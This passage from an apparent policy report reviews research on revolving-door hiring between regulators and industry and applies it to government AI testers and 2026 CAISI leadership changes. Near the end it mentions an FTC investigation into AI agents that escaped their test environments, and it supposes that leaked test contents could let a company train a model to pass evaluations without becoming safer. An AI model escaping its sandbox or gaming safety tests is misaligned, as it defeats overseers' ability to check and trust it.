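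Luechinger and Moser conclude that it is hard to think of an explanation other than conflicts of interest. That is fairly convincing for people who join the Pentagon, but much less so for people who leave it. As they acknowledge elsewhere, a former official can also teach a company how the Pentagon works and what it is likely to need, and their method cannot separate the value of that knowledge from the value of the official's contacts.

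Other studies give mixed results. Luechinger and Moser describe one by Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongsil So, in which shares rose by 0.69% when large companies appointed former politicians and officials to their boards. There was no such effect when the same companies appointed directors without political connections, so investors were not just welcoming any new director. But another study found that important news about Vice President Dick Cheney, including about his health, had no significant effect on companies with ties to him. If contacts alone were very valuable, news of his heart trouble should have hurt those companies.

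*Does the revolving door swing both ways?* (Houston and Ferris, 2015) found nearly the opposite of what Luechinger and Moser found. Companies that hired former politicians had unusually high returns over the long run, while companies whose managers entered politics did not. Long-run returns are harder to interpret than single-day returns, because many things unrelated to one hire can affect a company over a few years.

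### Former bank regulators

The best share-price evidence that former officials' knowledge is valuable to companies comes from financial firms. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied executives who had worked for the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or one of four other American financial regulators. The number of these executives per firm rose by 24% between 2001 and 2015. The former regulators earned more than other executives.

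Firms that hired a former official had an average abnormal return of 0.6%, after adjusting for the rest of the industry. The average was 0.8% when the former official became a board member or one of the three most senior executives. Other changes among the top three executives brought no positive return on average.

Shive and Forster also found that firm-specific swings in the share price shrank by about 7.5% of their usual level in the quarter after the hire. Firms also reduced their debt relative to their size, and those with a former regulator more often had an executive in charge of risk and a board risk committee. The effects were mostly stronger when the former regulator came from an agency that monitors firms' risk-taking than from one that mainly polices markets, such as the SEC.

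Firms did not become safer in this way when they hired someone from an agency that did not regulate them, or someone with no regulatory experience. These results fit what Shive and Forster call the schooling hypothesis, that firms hire former regulators to learn how to manage risk. If firms had been paying for protection from the regulator, we would expect them to take more risks afterwards. Shive and Forster also found little sign that regulators took fewer actions against the firms or fined them less.

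There are two reasons for caution. First, Shive and Forster could see only the enforcement actions that regulators made public, and much bank supervision happens in private. Second, a firm may have decided to become safer, perhaps because its regulator told it to, and then hired a former regulator as part of the plan. The official would then deserve only some of the credit for the lower risk. Some of the 0.6% might also reflect investors' relief that the firm was changing course, regardless of whom it hired.

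### Winning government contracts

Logan Emery and Mara Faccio studied government business, which many AI companies want. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, they traced the careers of 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018, and matched them with contracts from 187 federal agencies.

A firm that hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years was 74 to 87% more likely to get a contract from that agency in a given year than it had been three or more years before the hire. Hiring someone who had left longer ago made no detectable difference, which suggests that what former officials bring to a firm loses its value quickly.

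Emery and Faccio's findings are much closer to those of the lobbying studies than their terms suggest, since both show that recent links to people in office are valuable. Emery and Faccio say their results support the "knowledge" hypothesis, but they count personal connections as part of knowledge and contrast it with a corrupt exchange, in which a firm hires an official to reward earlier favours. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues would count the same connections as evidence against a pure expertise explanation.

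The contracts also became worse for the government. After hiring a former official, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and when they did, the price increases were 24% larger. These results came mainly from simpler contracts, so firms were probably not just hiring former officials to help with unusually complicated work. This is one of the few studies that measure a cost to the public as well as a gain to the company.

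However, firms were also 75% more likely to get a contract in the year before the hire. A firm that has just won a large Navy contract has a good reason to hire someone who understands the Navy. Emery and Faccio think firms tend to hire from an agency when they expect to do more business with it. So some of the increase after a hire is probably business the firm would have won anyway.

### Does it matter which agency an official comes from?

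Eckstein, Granov and Shillo argue on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the effect of the revolving door varies with the agency. Their evidence for this comes mostly from other people's research. They themselves measured how many of 6,430 directors and executives of S&P 500 companies had come from each agency, and when.

Among the executives studied, 83 came from the military, 65 from the Federal Reserve, 30 from the Defense Department and 13 from the SEC. Few or none came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Aviation Administration or the Environmental Protection Agency. These counts don't show how much companies value each background. The military is vastly larger than the Federal Reserve, so a Federal Reserve official is far more likely than a soldier to end up running a large company, even though more of the executives are former soldiers.

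More than a third of the former officials joined their company within two years of leaving government. The gap was shorter for people from Congress and the Federal Reserve than for those from the SEC, the Energy Department or the Justice Department. For Congress, this fits the evidence that political contacts lose value quickly, though different legal restrictions on what people may do after leaving could also explain it.

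### What carries over to AI companies?

The lobbying studies suggest that many of the Biden officials at AI companies had lost much of their value as contacts by the time they were hired. When Biden left office, their former colleagues in the White House left too, as if every senator a lobbyist knew had retired on the same day. The officials would still have known some career civil servants and Democrats in Congress, but a company that wanted access to the White House in 2025 should have paid more for Republicans. This makes it more likely that companies hired Biden's officials for their knowledge, or in case the Democrats returned to power.

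People who leave government AI testing bodies are harder to compare with anyone in these studies. Like bank examiners, they have looked closely at the risks companies take. But a bank pays for an examiner's knowledge partly because its regulator can punish it, and CAISI and UK AISI have no such power over AI companies. Knowing how they test models is therefore worth less than knowing how the Federal Reserve examines banks. Officials from the European Union's AI Office should be easier to compare with bank examiners, because the office can impose fines.

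A former tester's technical skill may be worth much more than a specialist lobbyist's expertise. Specialist lobbyists earned no premium because other lobbyists could easily learn their subject, but very few people can work out whether a model could help someone break into a power station's computers. A company would pay for that skill even if the person had never worked for a government, so only part of the salary should be counted as the value of hiring a former official.

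The study of government contracts probably applies best to people who help sell AI to the government. Dan Driscoll joined OpenAI two months after leaving the Army, well within the two years in which Emery and Faccio found an effect. But they studied contracts with the official's former agency, and Driscoll's job focuses on America's allies. Even if OpenAI's Army contracts grew, it would be hard to know whether Driscoll had helped win them or OpenAI had hired him because it expected them.

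Event studies have so far been impossible for the companies that matter most. Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Elizabeth Kelly, Chris Liddell and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had already joined, so there was no share price to react to the news of their joining. By 4 December the shares had traded on just 11 days, too few to estimate how they normally move with the market. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June, as Associated Press' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports, so there is no share price to study for its earlier hires either.

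Having a share price will not help much in measuring a former official's value, because these companies are so large. If a former official raised Anthropic's value by 0.8%, as in the studies of defence and finance, the official would be worth $12 billion. This is hard to believe of anyone whose main asset is their contacts. Luechinger and Moser found weak evidence that former officials are worth proportionally more to smaller companies, which makes sense if a useful contact is worth a fixed sum rather than a fixed percentage of the company's value.

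Suppose instead that an official is worth $50 million to Anthropic, or about 0.003% of the company's value. If the shares' abnormal return varied by 2% on an ordinary day, researchers would need more than a million such hires to detect the effect reliably. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft shares have traded for much longer than Anthropic's, but those companies are also far too big for the method to work well.

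Records of lobbying firms' fees and federal contracts are more promising. AI companies hire outside lobbying firms as well as employing their own lobbyists. Those firms have to report their fees, so researchers could check whether AI clients pay less when a lobbyist's former boss leaves office. They could also compare AI companies' federal contracts with each agency before and after each hire. Neither approach would show the financial value of someone like Kelly, whose job at Anthropic is to help schools and charities use Claude.

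## Do regulators act differently when industry may hire them?

Lobbying fees and share prices indicate what former officials are worth after they move. A more serious worry is that officials who hope for industry jobs treat the industry differently while they still regulate it. The human-capital explanation predicts that they will be stricter than their colleagues, and the rent-seeking explanation predicts that they will be more lenient. Researchers test these predictions by finding out where officials went after leaving government and examining what they had done in office.

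### Lawyers who take companies to court

The SEC sues companies that misstate their accounts, and its lawyers can later earn much more at the law firms that defend such companies. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) covers 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 of these cases between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere.

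deHaan and colleagues measured how tough these lawyers were by the damages, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. A lawyer who charges a chief executive makes an influential enemy, which someone looking for a job might prefer to avoid. Wins and losses would be a poor measure because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement, which can mean anything from a near-surrender by the SEC to full penalties.

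Overall, the lawyers who left for law firms differed little from the rest. They won higher damages in cases that involved damages, but their cases were no more likely to involve criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that specialised in SEC work. DeHaan and colleagues measured specialisation by counting how often each firm appeared for the defence in the cases they studied. The typical departing lawyer joined a firm that had appeared once. Joining a firm that had appeared twice was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The lawyers whose SEC experience was most useful to their next employer had therefore been the toughest, as the human-capital explanation predicts.

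The SEC lawyers who went to specialist firms may have been better lawyers, who would have won more and found good jobs even if they had never thought about their next employer. The results held when deHaan and colleagues allowed for the lawyers' education, experience and estimated likelihood of leaving. They add that if ability were the whole explanation, everyone who left for a good job should have been tougher, not only those who went to specialist firms. This argument is less convincing, because specialist firms are probably the best judges of which SEC lawyers are good.

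The study also found some signs of rent-seeking. The link between specialist employers and criminal proceedings was weaker for lawyers at the SEC's Washington headquarters, who had the best access to senior officials. Damages were lower when the defending firms employed more former SEC lawyers. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC charged chief executives less often, but this difference disappeared in a comparison of 15 lawyers' last-year cases with their own earlier ones.

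The study's main weakness is that most of these lawyers took over a case only after the SEC had decided to bring it. The biggest favour an official can do for a company is to drop the case, and the SEC does not reveal which investigations it drops. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of such favours in cases with heavy press coverage, where the SEC had little choice but to sue and a lenient lawyer would have had to seek lighter charges instead. They found no evidence that lawyers did this.

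None of the lawyers joined a firm they had opposed in these cases. The study can therefore show that future law-firm employees were tough in general, but not how they would have treated the firm that later hired them.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) were able to test whether regulators favour particular prospective employers. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. Many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. The cover page of the office's letters names both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is.

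Tabakovic and Wollmann matched just over a million patent applications with the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of about 8 to 12 percentage points.

To explain what such a difference might mean, they use a simple model, which in words is roughly:

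treatment of a firm = θ × wish to work there + what the firm seems to deserve

θ (theta) is above zero if the examiner does favours for a firm in the hope of a job there, and zero if such hopes make no difference. It is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how much an examiner wants to work at a firm, and that wish may be related to whether the firm's applications deserve approval. Suppose an examiner happens to receive several excellent applications from one firm, approves them, comes to admire the firm and later goes to work there. The firm would have a high approval rate even though θ was zero.

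This innocent explanation is less likely because the patent office distributes applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners can't choose easy ones from firms they like. Tabakovic and Wollmann could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms, while allowing for how well each firm did with other examiners.

The leniency was also greater when private employers were adding many jobs, averaging 16 percentage points in those years and 7.4 points in years when they were adding few. If it reflected only examiners' honest opinions of a firm's applications, it should not have varied with the state of the economy.

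Another test used the location of examiners' universities, since people often like to work near where they studied. Examiners who later left for law firms had granted more patents to firms near their old university. They had chosen the university before they saw any applications, so the applications could not have caused their preference for the area. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern, which makes local loyalty an unlikely explanation.

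Examiners also favoured other firms in the same postal district as the firm that eventually hired them. Those firms had grant rates about 5 points higher, presumably because the examiner might have worked for them too.

The patents were also broader and probably worse. Examiners normally make applicants narrow their claims by adding qualifications, which lengthens the shortest independent claim by about 65 words on average. The increase was about 12 to 14 words smaller when the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner. Later patents cited these patents 21% to 27% less often, and citations are a common but rough measure of patent quality.

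But the patents that these examiners granted to other firms received about 6% to 9% more citations than patents their colleagues granted. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to read much into this, but the examiners who left may have been better than average at their jobs and still biased towards the firms they hoped to join, in which case both explanations of the revolving door could be right about the same person.

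These results could arise without anyone making a deal, because an examiner who is about to ask a firm for a job may not want to annoy it. The study doesn't show whether the leniency helped anyone get hired. It also doesn't show whether the patent office would be better off if it barred examiners from joining these firms, since a ban might discourage talented people from applying to work there.

### Regulatory schooling

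Officials could also serve their own careers by making regulation more complicated. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi call one version of this idea "regulatory schooling". Officials learn complicated rules at work, which makes them more valuable to industry later, so they have a reason to favour such rules. (This differs from Shive and Forster's schooling hypothesis, in which the firms do the learning.)

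*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses more than 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. It compares movement in and out of these agencies with the number of severe orders the agencies issued to banks in each state and year. If officials trade leniency for jobs, fewer should leave for banks when enforcement is intense. If the regulatory schooling hypothesis is right, more people should join the agencies at such times to learn the rules, and more should leave for banks that will pay for that knowledge.

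More people joined and left banking regulators when enforcement was intense, although departures rose much less. This fits regulatory schooling better than an exchange of favours. But Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve to some extent". They counted departures without knowing whether the officials who left had been strict or lenient. A bank that has just received a severe order needs people who understand such orders, and it might still choose a lenient examiner. They also measured the amount of enforcement, not the complexity of the rules, so the result fits the ordinary human-capital explanation as well as it fits regulatory schooling.

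The data do show that bank regulators have trouble keeping staff. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The most educated left soonest, and departures rose during economic booms.

The legal scholar Wentong Zheng argues in *The revolving door* (2015) that officials can increase industry's needs as well as compete to meet them. The other explanations take those needs as given. An official who extends an agency's authority, seeks higher penalties or writes a vague standard in place of a clear one gives companies more reason to pay for advice, and can then leave and provide it.

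Most banks could follow a rule that they hold $8 of their own money for every $100 they lend without hiring help. But if the rule required an "appropriate" amount given 40 listed factors, a former official who knows how the agency weighs those factors could charge a great deal for advice.

If Zheng is right, tough enforcement is harder to interpret. An official may be doing the job well to impress employers, which would benefit the public, or creating work for a future practice, which might burden the public with needless complexity. Zheng offers this argument as a possibility for others to test and does not claim that every official thinks this way.

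### The people in charge

Ran Duchin and Yudong Wang tested a question close to this one in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (2024). They traced the careers, from university onwards, of the heads of 50 US agencies that issued fines between 2000 and 2022. They give the number of officials as roughly 500 in one place and 1,338 in another. About 69% had worked in the private sector before taking the top job, and 64% went there afterwards.

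*Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), a summary of a later version of the study, counts agency heads as revolving-door regulators if they worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after leading the agency. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under these heads than under others, and imposed nearly six times as much in penalties. They also issued more rules that added regulation, but not more that removed it. These comparisons account for differences between agencies and between years.

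The penalty figure is less reliable than the number of actions, because a few very large cases can make up most of the dollar total. Large cases also take years, so the previous head may deserve some of the credit. But even the 53% is hard to explain if agency heads were generally lenient with industry in the hope of a job.

Rules under revolving-door heads were also 45% to 60% more likely to be of above-average complexity, which Duchin and Wang measured by counting the words in each rule, commands such as "must", and logical terms such as "if" and "or". Zheng would predict this, but there are other possible reasons. Someone who has worked in an industry may write detailed rules because they know how the industry gets around simple ones. Many of the "ifs" could also be exemptions that companies asked for, which would make the complexity a sign of rent-seeking.

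Another problem is that the definition of a revolving-door regulator covers heads who had worked in industry before as well as after. They could have been stricter because they hoped for a future job or because past experience had taught them where to look.

Politics also affects the timing of these moves. Duchin and Wang found that moves between government and the private sector were 86% more likely after the presidency changed parties. Officials who supported the incoming president's party were 270% more likely to move into government, and those who did not were 99% more likely to move to the private sector. These results held when they excluded appointments to the top jobs. This supports the view that the election itself explains part of the rush of Biden officials into AI companies. Officials who know an election is coming have a reason to please possible employers beforehand, but if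 their party loses, they would have to leave whether or not they had done so.

In *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019), two law professors argue that research on the SEC has concentrated on the wrong people, its junior staff. They say junior staff have little chance to do favours because they work together and several levels of superiors review their work. Division heads have much more freedom. They decide which problems deserve attention, so they can keep a case from starting without having to overrule a junior lawyer.

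The SEC increasingly hires its division heads from the private sector. Of the people who became division heads or general counsels between 1976 and 1996, 7 of 26 had come from the private sector within the previous 18 months. From 1997 to 2017, 23 of 31 had. The SEC had good reason to hire them, because financial markets were becoming more complicated and it needed people who understood them, while few of its career staff had worked in them. In 1979 it chose Edward Greene, a partner at a law firm, to run the division that oversees what companies disclose to investors. In the early 1980s the SEC reorganised its disclosure rules so that established companies could raise money much faster, and Cox and Thomas think this required knowledge of markets that the career staff lacked.

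Cox and Thomas worry more about outlook than about favours. A division head who has spent 20 years advising banks may sincerely see a problem as the banks do and never ask whether it needs a new rule. This would be a form of capture that involves neither manipulation nor hopes of a future job.

Their evidence shows where the leaders came from, but not that leaders from outside made worse decisions. Duchin and Wang's results suggest that such leaders may enforce more. Both papers can still be right, because counts of fines and rules leave out the problems an agency ignored. For example, a division could set a record for fines over late paperwork while missing a fraud.

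Junior staff can also do harm without making any important decisions. Cox and Thomas describe a case at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies. Prosecutors charged some of its staff with telling the accounting firm KPMG, while negotiating for jobs there, which of its audits the board was likely to inspect. Reviewing the staff's inspection reports would not have revealed this, because the favour was advance warning rather than a lenient report.

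### Why do the results differ?

The patent examiners had much more freedom than the SEC lawyers. A supervisor has to approve a junior examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a formality, because supervisors are busy and rejecting work slows their unit down. The SEC put an average of more than two lawyers on each case, and they reported to superiors. A lawyer who wanted to go easy on a defendant would need the others to go along, and they might object.

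Regulators with more freedom do not always favour industry, though. State insurance commissioners have a good deal of freedom, and research on them is mixed. Duchin and Wang cite a study that found that commissioners who later moved to the private sector were more lenient. Another study, cited by deHaan and colleagues, compared states with regulated insurance prices and found no evidence that consumers there paid more because of commissioners' careers.

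Publicity probably discourages favours as well. Newspapers report lawsuits against large companies, but hardly anyone except the applicant notices a patent for a disk drive. Publicity alone does not prevent favours, however. Lucca and colleagues cite a study of the Federal Communications Commission, whose members vote on rules for broadcasters and telephone companies. Members who later worked in the industry supported it more in their last year in office, though Dal Bó has pointed out that members' party loyalties make such results hard to interpret.

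Skill is useful to every possible employer, whereas a favour is useful mainly to the company that receives it. An official who might work for any of 200 firms should therefore put more effort into a reputation for skill than one with few possible employers. But in the patent study, examiners were lenient towards a whole neighbourhood of law firms, so an official with many possible employers might instead be lenient towards all of them.

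Whether officials who hope to be hired do better by being strict or lenient depends on whether their prospective employers gain from strictness. Law firms that defend companies against the SEC get more business when companies fear the SEC, so an aggressive prosecutor helps their business as well as being a good hire. Patent law firms are paid to get patents, so a strict examiner makes their work harder. This could explain why SEC lawyers and patent examiners behaved so differently, although both hoped to join law firms. The law professor Donald Langevoort, whom Cox and Thomas quote, thinks the shrewdest SEC lawyers push hard but "leave something on the table" for the defence lawyer to take credit for.

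Some of the disagreement also comes from what researchers measured. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with one another, so they would have missed an official who was tough on everyone except one favourite firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for such favouritism. Joseph Kalmenovitz and his colleagues compared officials before and after legal limits on their later jobs began to apply. Duchin and Wang report that, in this research, SEC lawyers brought more enforcement actions once the limits were stricter, which suggests that the prospect of a job had been holding them back. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, also found that many federal employees' salaries were just below the level at which such limits start.

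Lawyers' choice of which cases to bring may explain why this result differs from that of deHaan and colleagues. A lawyer could bring fewer cases to stay on good terms with industry and still fight hard in court to impress it.

### What might this mean for AI testers?

No one appears to have studied whether government AI testers treat a company differently when they hope to work there. The following argument is extrapolated from other industries and is not a finding about anyone at CAISI or UK AISI.

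Several conditions at these bodies resemble those at the patent office. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a tester who hopes to join one has probably tested its models. The companies also pay far more than governments. Tabakovic and Wollmann put a patent examiner's pay after two years at roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while an examiner with a law degree could start as a patent attorney on as much as $160,000. That gap was apparently enough to affect some examiners' decisions.

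Testers also have freedom in how thoroughly they search, which is difficult to check. A tester might spend two days looking for a way around a model's safeguards and find nothing, when a week's work would have found one. The report would look the same as one on a model with excellent safeguards. If the body never publishes the report, outsiders can't even ask how long the tester tried. Colleagues could ask, which should be easier at UK AISI than at a very small office like CAISI.

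But an AI company has good reasons to want a strict tester, at least in private. If a government tester finds a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, the company can fix the problem before release. It also learns that the tester is very good, and has much more reason to hire them than a tester who found nothing. In this respect, AI testers are more like SEC lawyers than patent examiners.

The company's interests change when a test result becomes public or delays a release. Hoping for a job there would therefore probably have little effect on how hard testers attack a model, and might even make them try harder. They would be more likely to be lenient when wording a published summary, deciding what to leave out, or advising a minister on whether a danger is serious. A review of only the technical work could miss this leniency.

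Testers could also do a company a favour like the one in the KPMG case, by telling it what the next test will contain. A company that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them without making it any safer. Such a leak would be easiest to hide where the tests are secret, as many tests for dangerous abilities have to be.

Voluntary access gives a body a reason to be lenient even if its staff don't want industry jobs, because a company it embarrasses may not give it access to the next model. This would make rent-seeking hard to detect, since an outsider would see lenient reports in either case. However, the need for access should affect everyone's reports on a company, while career hopes should affect mainly the reports of people who want to work there.

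Cox and Thomas's argument probably applies strongly to directors, because they negotiate access, choose which dangers to study and what to publish, and meet the companies' executives more often than junior testers do. A director who came from an AI company might sincerely think the dangers its staff worry about are the important ones. Geoffrey Irving's remark about "AI lab blinders" suggests this can happen even to people who care a great deal about safety.

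Zheng's argument seems weaker for CAISI and UK AISI, whose testing schemes are voluntary. If a tester made its scheme very complicated, companies could refuse to take part, and demand for the tester's knowledge would fall. The EU's AI Office has binding rules to enforce, so companies have to understand even a complicated requirement, and the office's officials would gain more from writing one.

It would be hard to test any of this as Tabakovic and Wollmann did. They had a million decisions, nearly all made by identifiable individuals, and cases were assigned almost at random. An AI testing body examines far fewer models, teams do much of the work, and the public rarely learns who tested what. The bodies could learn more by having a second team repeat some tests without seeing the first team's results. If people who later joined a company had regularly missed problems in its models that the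 second team found, that would be a reason to suspect leniency, though with so few cases bad luck could produce much the same pattern.

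## How do governments treat people who come from AI companies?

Someone who has just left an AI company may be as tempted to treat it leniently as someone who hopes to join one. A government could avoid this by refusing to hire such people, but it would lose many of the candidates who know the most capable models best. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose a former AI company employee to run CAISI, but he held the job for only days.

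### Collin Burns

Collin Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic. At OpenAI he was lead author on a 2023 study of whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Few people outside the companies have done this kind of research on leading models, so he had unusually good technical qualifications for the job.

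According to the Washington Post, whose report MeriTalk summarises, the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also says that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, after four days, but it may have relied on the Post's report.

The other account comes from the Commerce Department. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an article for the conservative news site the Daily Signal, reports that Commerce had chosen Burns but picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but gave no reason.

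These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone four days into a job is usually still going through the formalities, so whether Burns lost the post or never got it is mostly a matter of wording. A department might also say it was going in "a different direction" if the White House had told it to drop someone. The accounts mainly disagree about who made the decision, and only the Post's gives a motive.

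A later statement by Commerce makes the Post's account more likely. When Fall left in July, a Commerce official told Mills that Fall's appointment had always been meant to be temporary. The department had not said so in April, when it announced him as CAISI's next director. If the official's statement is true, Commerce dropped Burns, its first choice, for a stopgap, which suggests that removing Burns mattered more to the department than appointing Fall. Otherwise, the department's explanations of these changes deserve less trust.

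It is odd that the White House had to "realise" where Burns had worked, since anyone could have looked it up. Commerce may not have cleared the choice with the president's staff. In October a White House official said coordination problems with Commerce were the reason for the plan to move CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters.

There was also a legitimate reason to worry about Burns. Anthropic is one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, so he would have been in charge of judging his former colleagues' work. But this conflict already existed when Commerce chose him, and the department could have asked him to recuse himself from decisions about Anthropic.

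### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

During Trump's first term, Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds much of America's physical science research. So he knew how to manage government scientists, and he did not come to CAISI straight from a company whose models it tested.

Fall still had to deal with Anthropic. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the export controls that led the company to take its newest models offline. Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at a G7 meeting, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Burns would have been in a very awkward position if he had still been director, because his department was restricting the company he had just left.

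Fall resigned in July after three months. NDTV reported that the administration had not said why. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, also took over as acting head of CAISI. He too came from outside the AI companies, having been dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). Commerce told Mills that it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. In late November, NIST's page about the centre, by then called CAISSI, still listed no director.

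The director's job may also matter less than it did. Around April, the month Burns was removed, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to Reuters: the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross. In November the White House put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in temporary charge of the cyber office as well (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). If the October plan has gone ahead, the centre's three most important officials now answer to Kratsios and Clayton, regardless of who formally runs it.

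So many changes in one year probably make the job harder to fill. A researcher at an AI company would have to give up a large salary, and perhaps shares, for a post that the last such candidate held for only four days. People from universities and other parts of government would give up less.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants a law that would make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk. The law would make the office harder to abolish but would not by itself stop a president's staff from removing its director.

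### The halt to published evaluations

On 9 June, while Fall was director, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in CAISI as worries about national security grew. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing the results of its frontier model tests.

Budd (2026) supported the administration's security aims and praised the National Security Agency's expertise, but argued that published tests help companies that build on AI models and researchers outside government. CAISI had also used its reports to show how Chinese models compared with American ones. One report described serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so businesses that read it could avoid those models. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work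 and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

Any halt was incomplete, because NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. The order may have covered only American models, or the White House may have relaxed it. Publishing only the tests of Chinese models would help the United States compete with China, but Americans would learn little about the models that most of them use.

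No evidence links the halt to the changes of director. Burns had left weeks earlier, and Fall left weeks later without a public explanation. A simpler possible reason for the secrecy is the executive order of 2 June, which included a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. Having just decided to classify such tests, the White House might have silenced CAISI under any director.

### One company or the whole industry?

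Burns's removal could mean that the Trump administration distrusts anyone from the AI industry. Its other appointments make this very unlikely.

Michael Kratsios went from industry to government twice. He worked for the investor Peter Thiel before joining the first Trump administration, where he became the US chief technology officer. He then became a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and whose customers have included several companies that build frontier models. Trump chose him in December 2024 to lead the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Senate confirmed him in March 2025.

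Sriram Krishnan had held product jobs at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter and was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, when Trump chose him as a senior adviser on AI policy. His appointment caused a row on the American right, which Brady (2026), in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*, attributes to his support for skilled immigration. He helped shape the administration's AI Action Plan and left at the end of June 2026 to start a policy institution outside government, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

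Krishnan and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then AI czar, were among the main architects of the administration's AI policy, according to Axios. People with venture capital backgrounds might favour light regulation because it would help companies like those they had invested in. If the White House had wanted to keep the industry's interests out of AI policy, it would have had more reason to worry about Krishnan and Sacks than about the director of a small testing office with no enforcement power.

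None of these men came from a company that builds frontier models, but it is also hard to believe that the White House objected to everyone from such companies. In June 2025 the US Army made Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, a part-time officer in its reserve, along with executives from Meta and Palantir. An Army adviser has much less say over AI policy than CAISI's director would, but the administration was evidently not avoiding everyone from OpenAI. Burns had worked there too, and the reports about his removal mention only Anthropic as the reason.

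The administration also treated Anthropic differently from its competitors. During the Pentagon's dispute with the company, the government made new deals with other frontier companies. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that the White House considered an executive order against the company. Yet Mitchell notes that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model at about the time Burns lost his post.

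Some of the hostility was personal. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), about the June dispute over Anthropic's newest models, says the earlier fight with the Pentagon was partly due to negotiators disliking each other. A White House official told Axios the two disputes were unrelated, but also complained that Anthropic had communicated badly in both. If officials disliked Anthropic's people this much, they could have objected to Burns even if they had nothing against him personally.

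The White House may also have objected to Burns's interest in AI safety. When Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, he complained about people using national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and some officials may have associated safety research with the Biden administration. The institute's head of AI safety under Biden was Paul Christiano, another safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. However, Burns's research was already well known when Commerce chose him, so at least some people in the administration did not mind it.

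Burns was both a safety researcher and a recent Anthropic employee, so his case can't completely separate these explanations. A clearer test would be how the White House treats a safety researcher who came directly from OpenAI, or someone from Anthropic's sales team. But the evidence so far suggests that the objection was mainly to Anthropic.

When the government bars people from a company that is in a dispute with the president, it does little to prevent regulatory capture, because people from companies on good terms with the president can still join. If this continued, officials with industry backgrounds would come mostly from the companies the government was least inclined to challenge.

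By autumn Trump was relying less on Silicon Valley. Reuters' *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026) reports that on 19 September he promised a new AI czar and an "AI force" but gave no names or details. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, who is not from an AI company, as czar. Clayton chaired the SEC and was then a federal prosecutor in New York before he became intelligence chief, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

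Trump also named Clayton and three other officials to lead what he now called the Super Intelligence Force. One of them, the government's personnel director Scott Kupor, used to be the managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's old firm. Another, the Pentagon's research chief Emil Michael, used to be an executive at Uber. The third, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. The force has no budget and no legal authority of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

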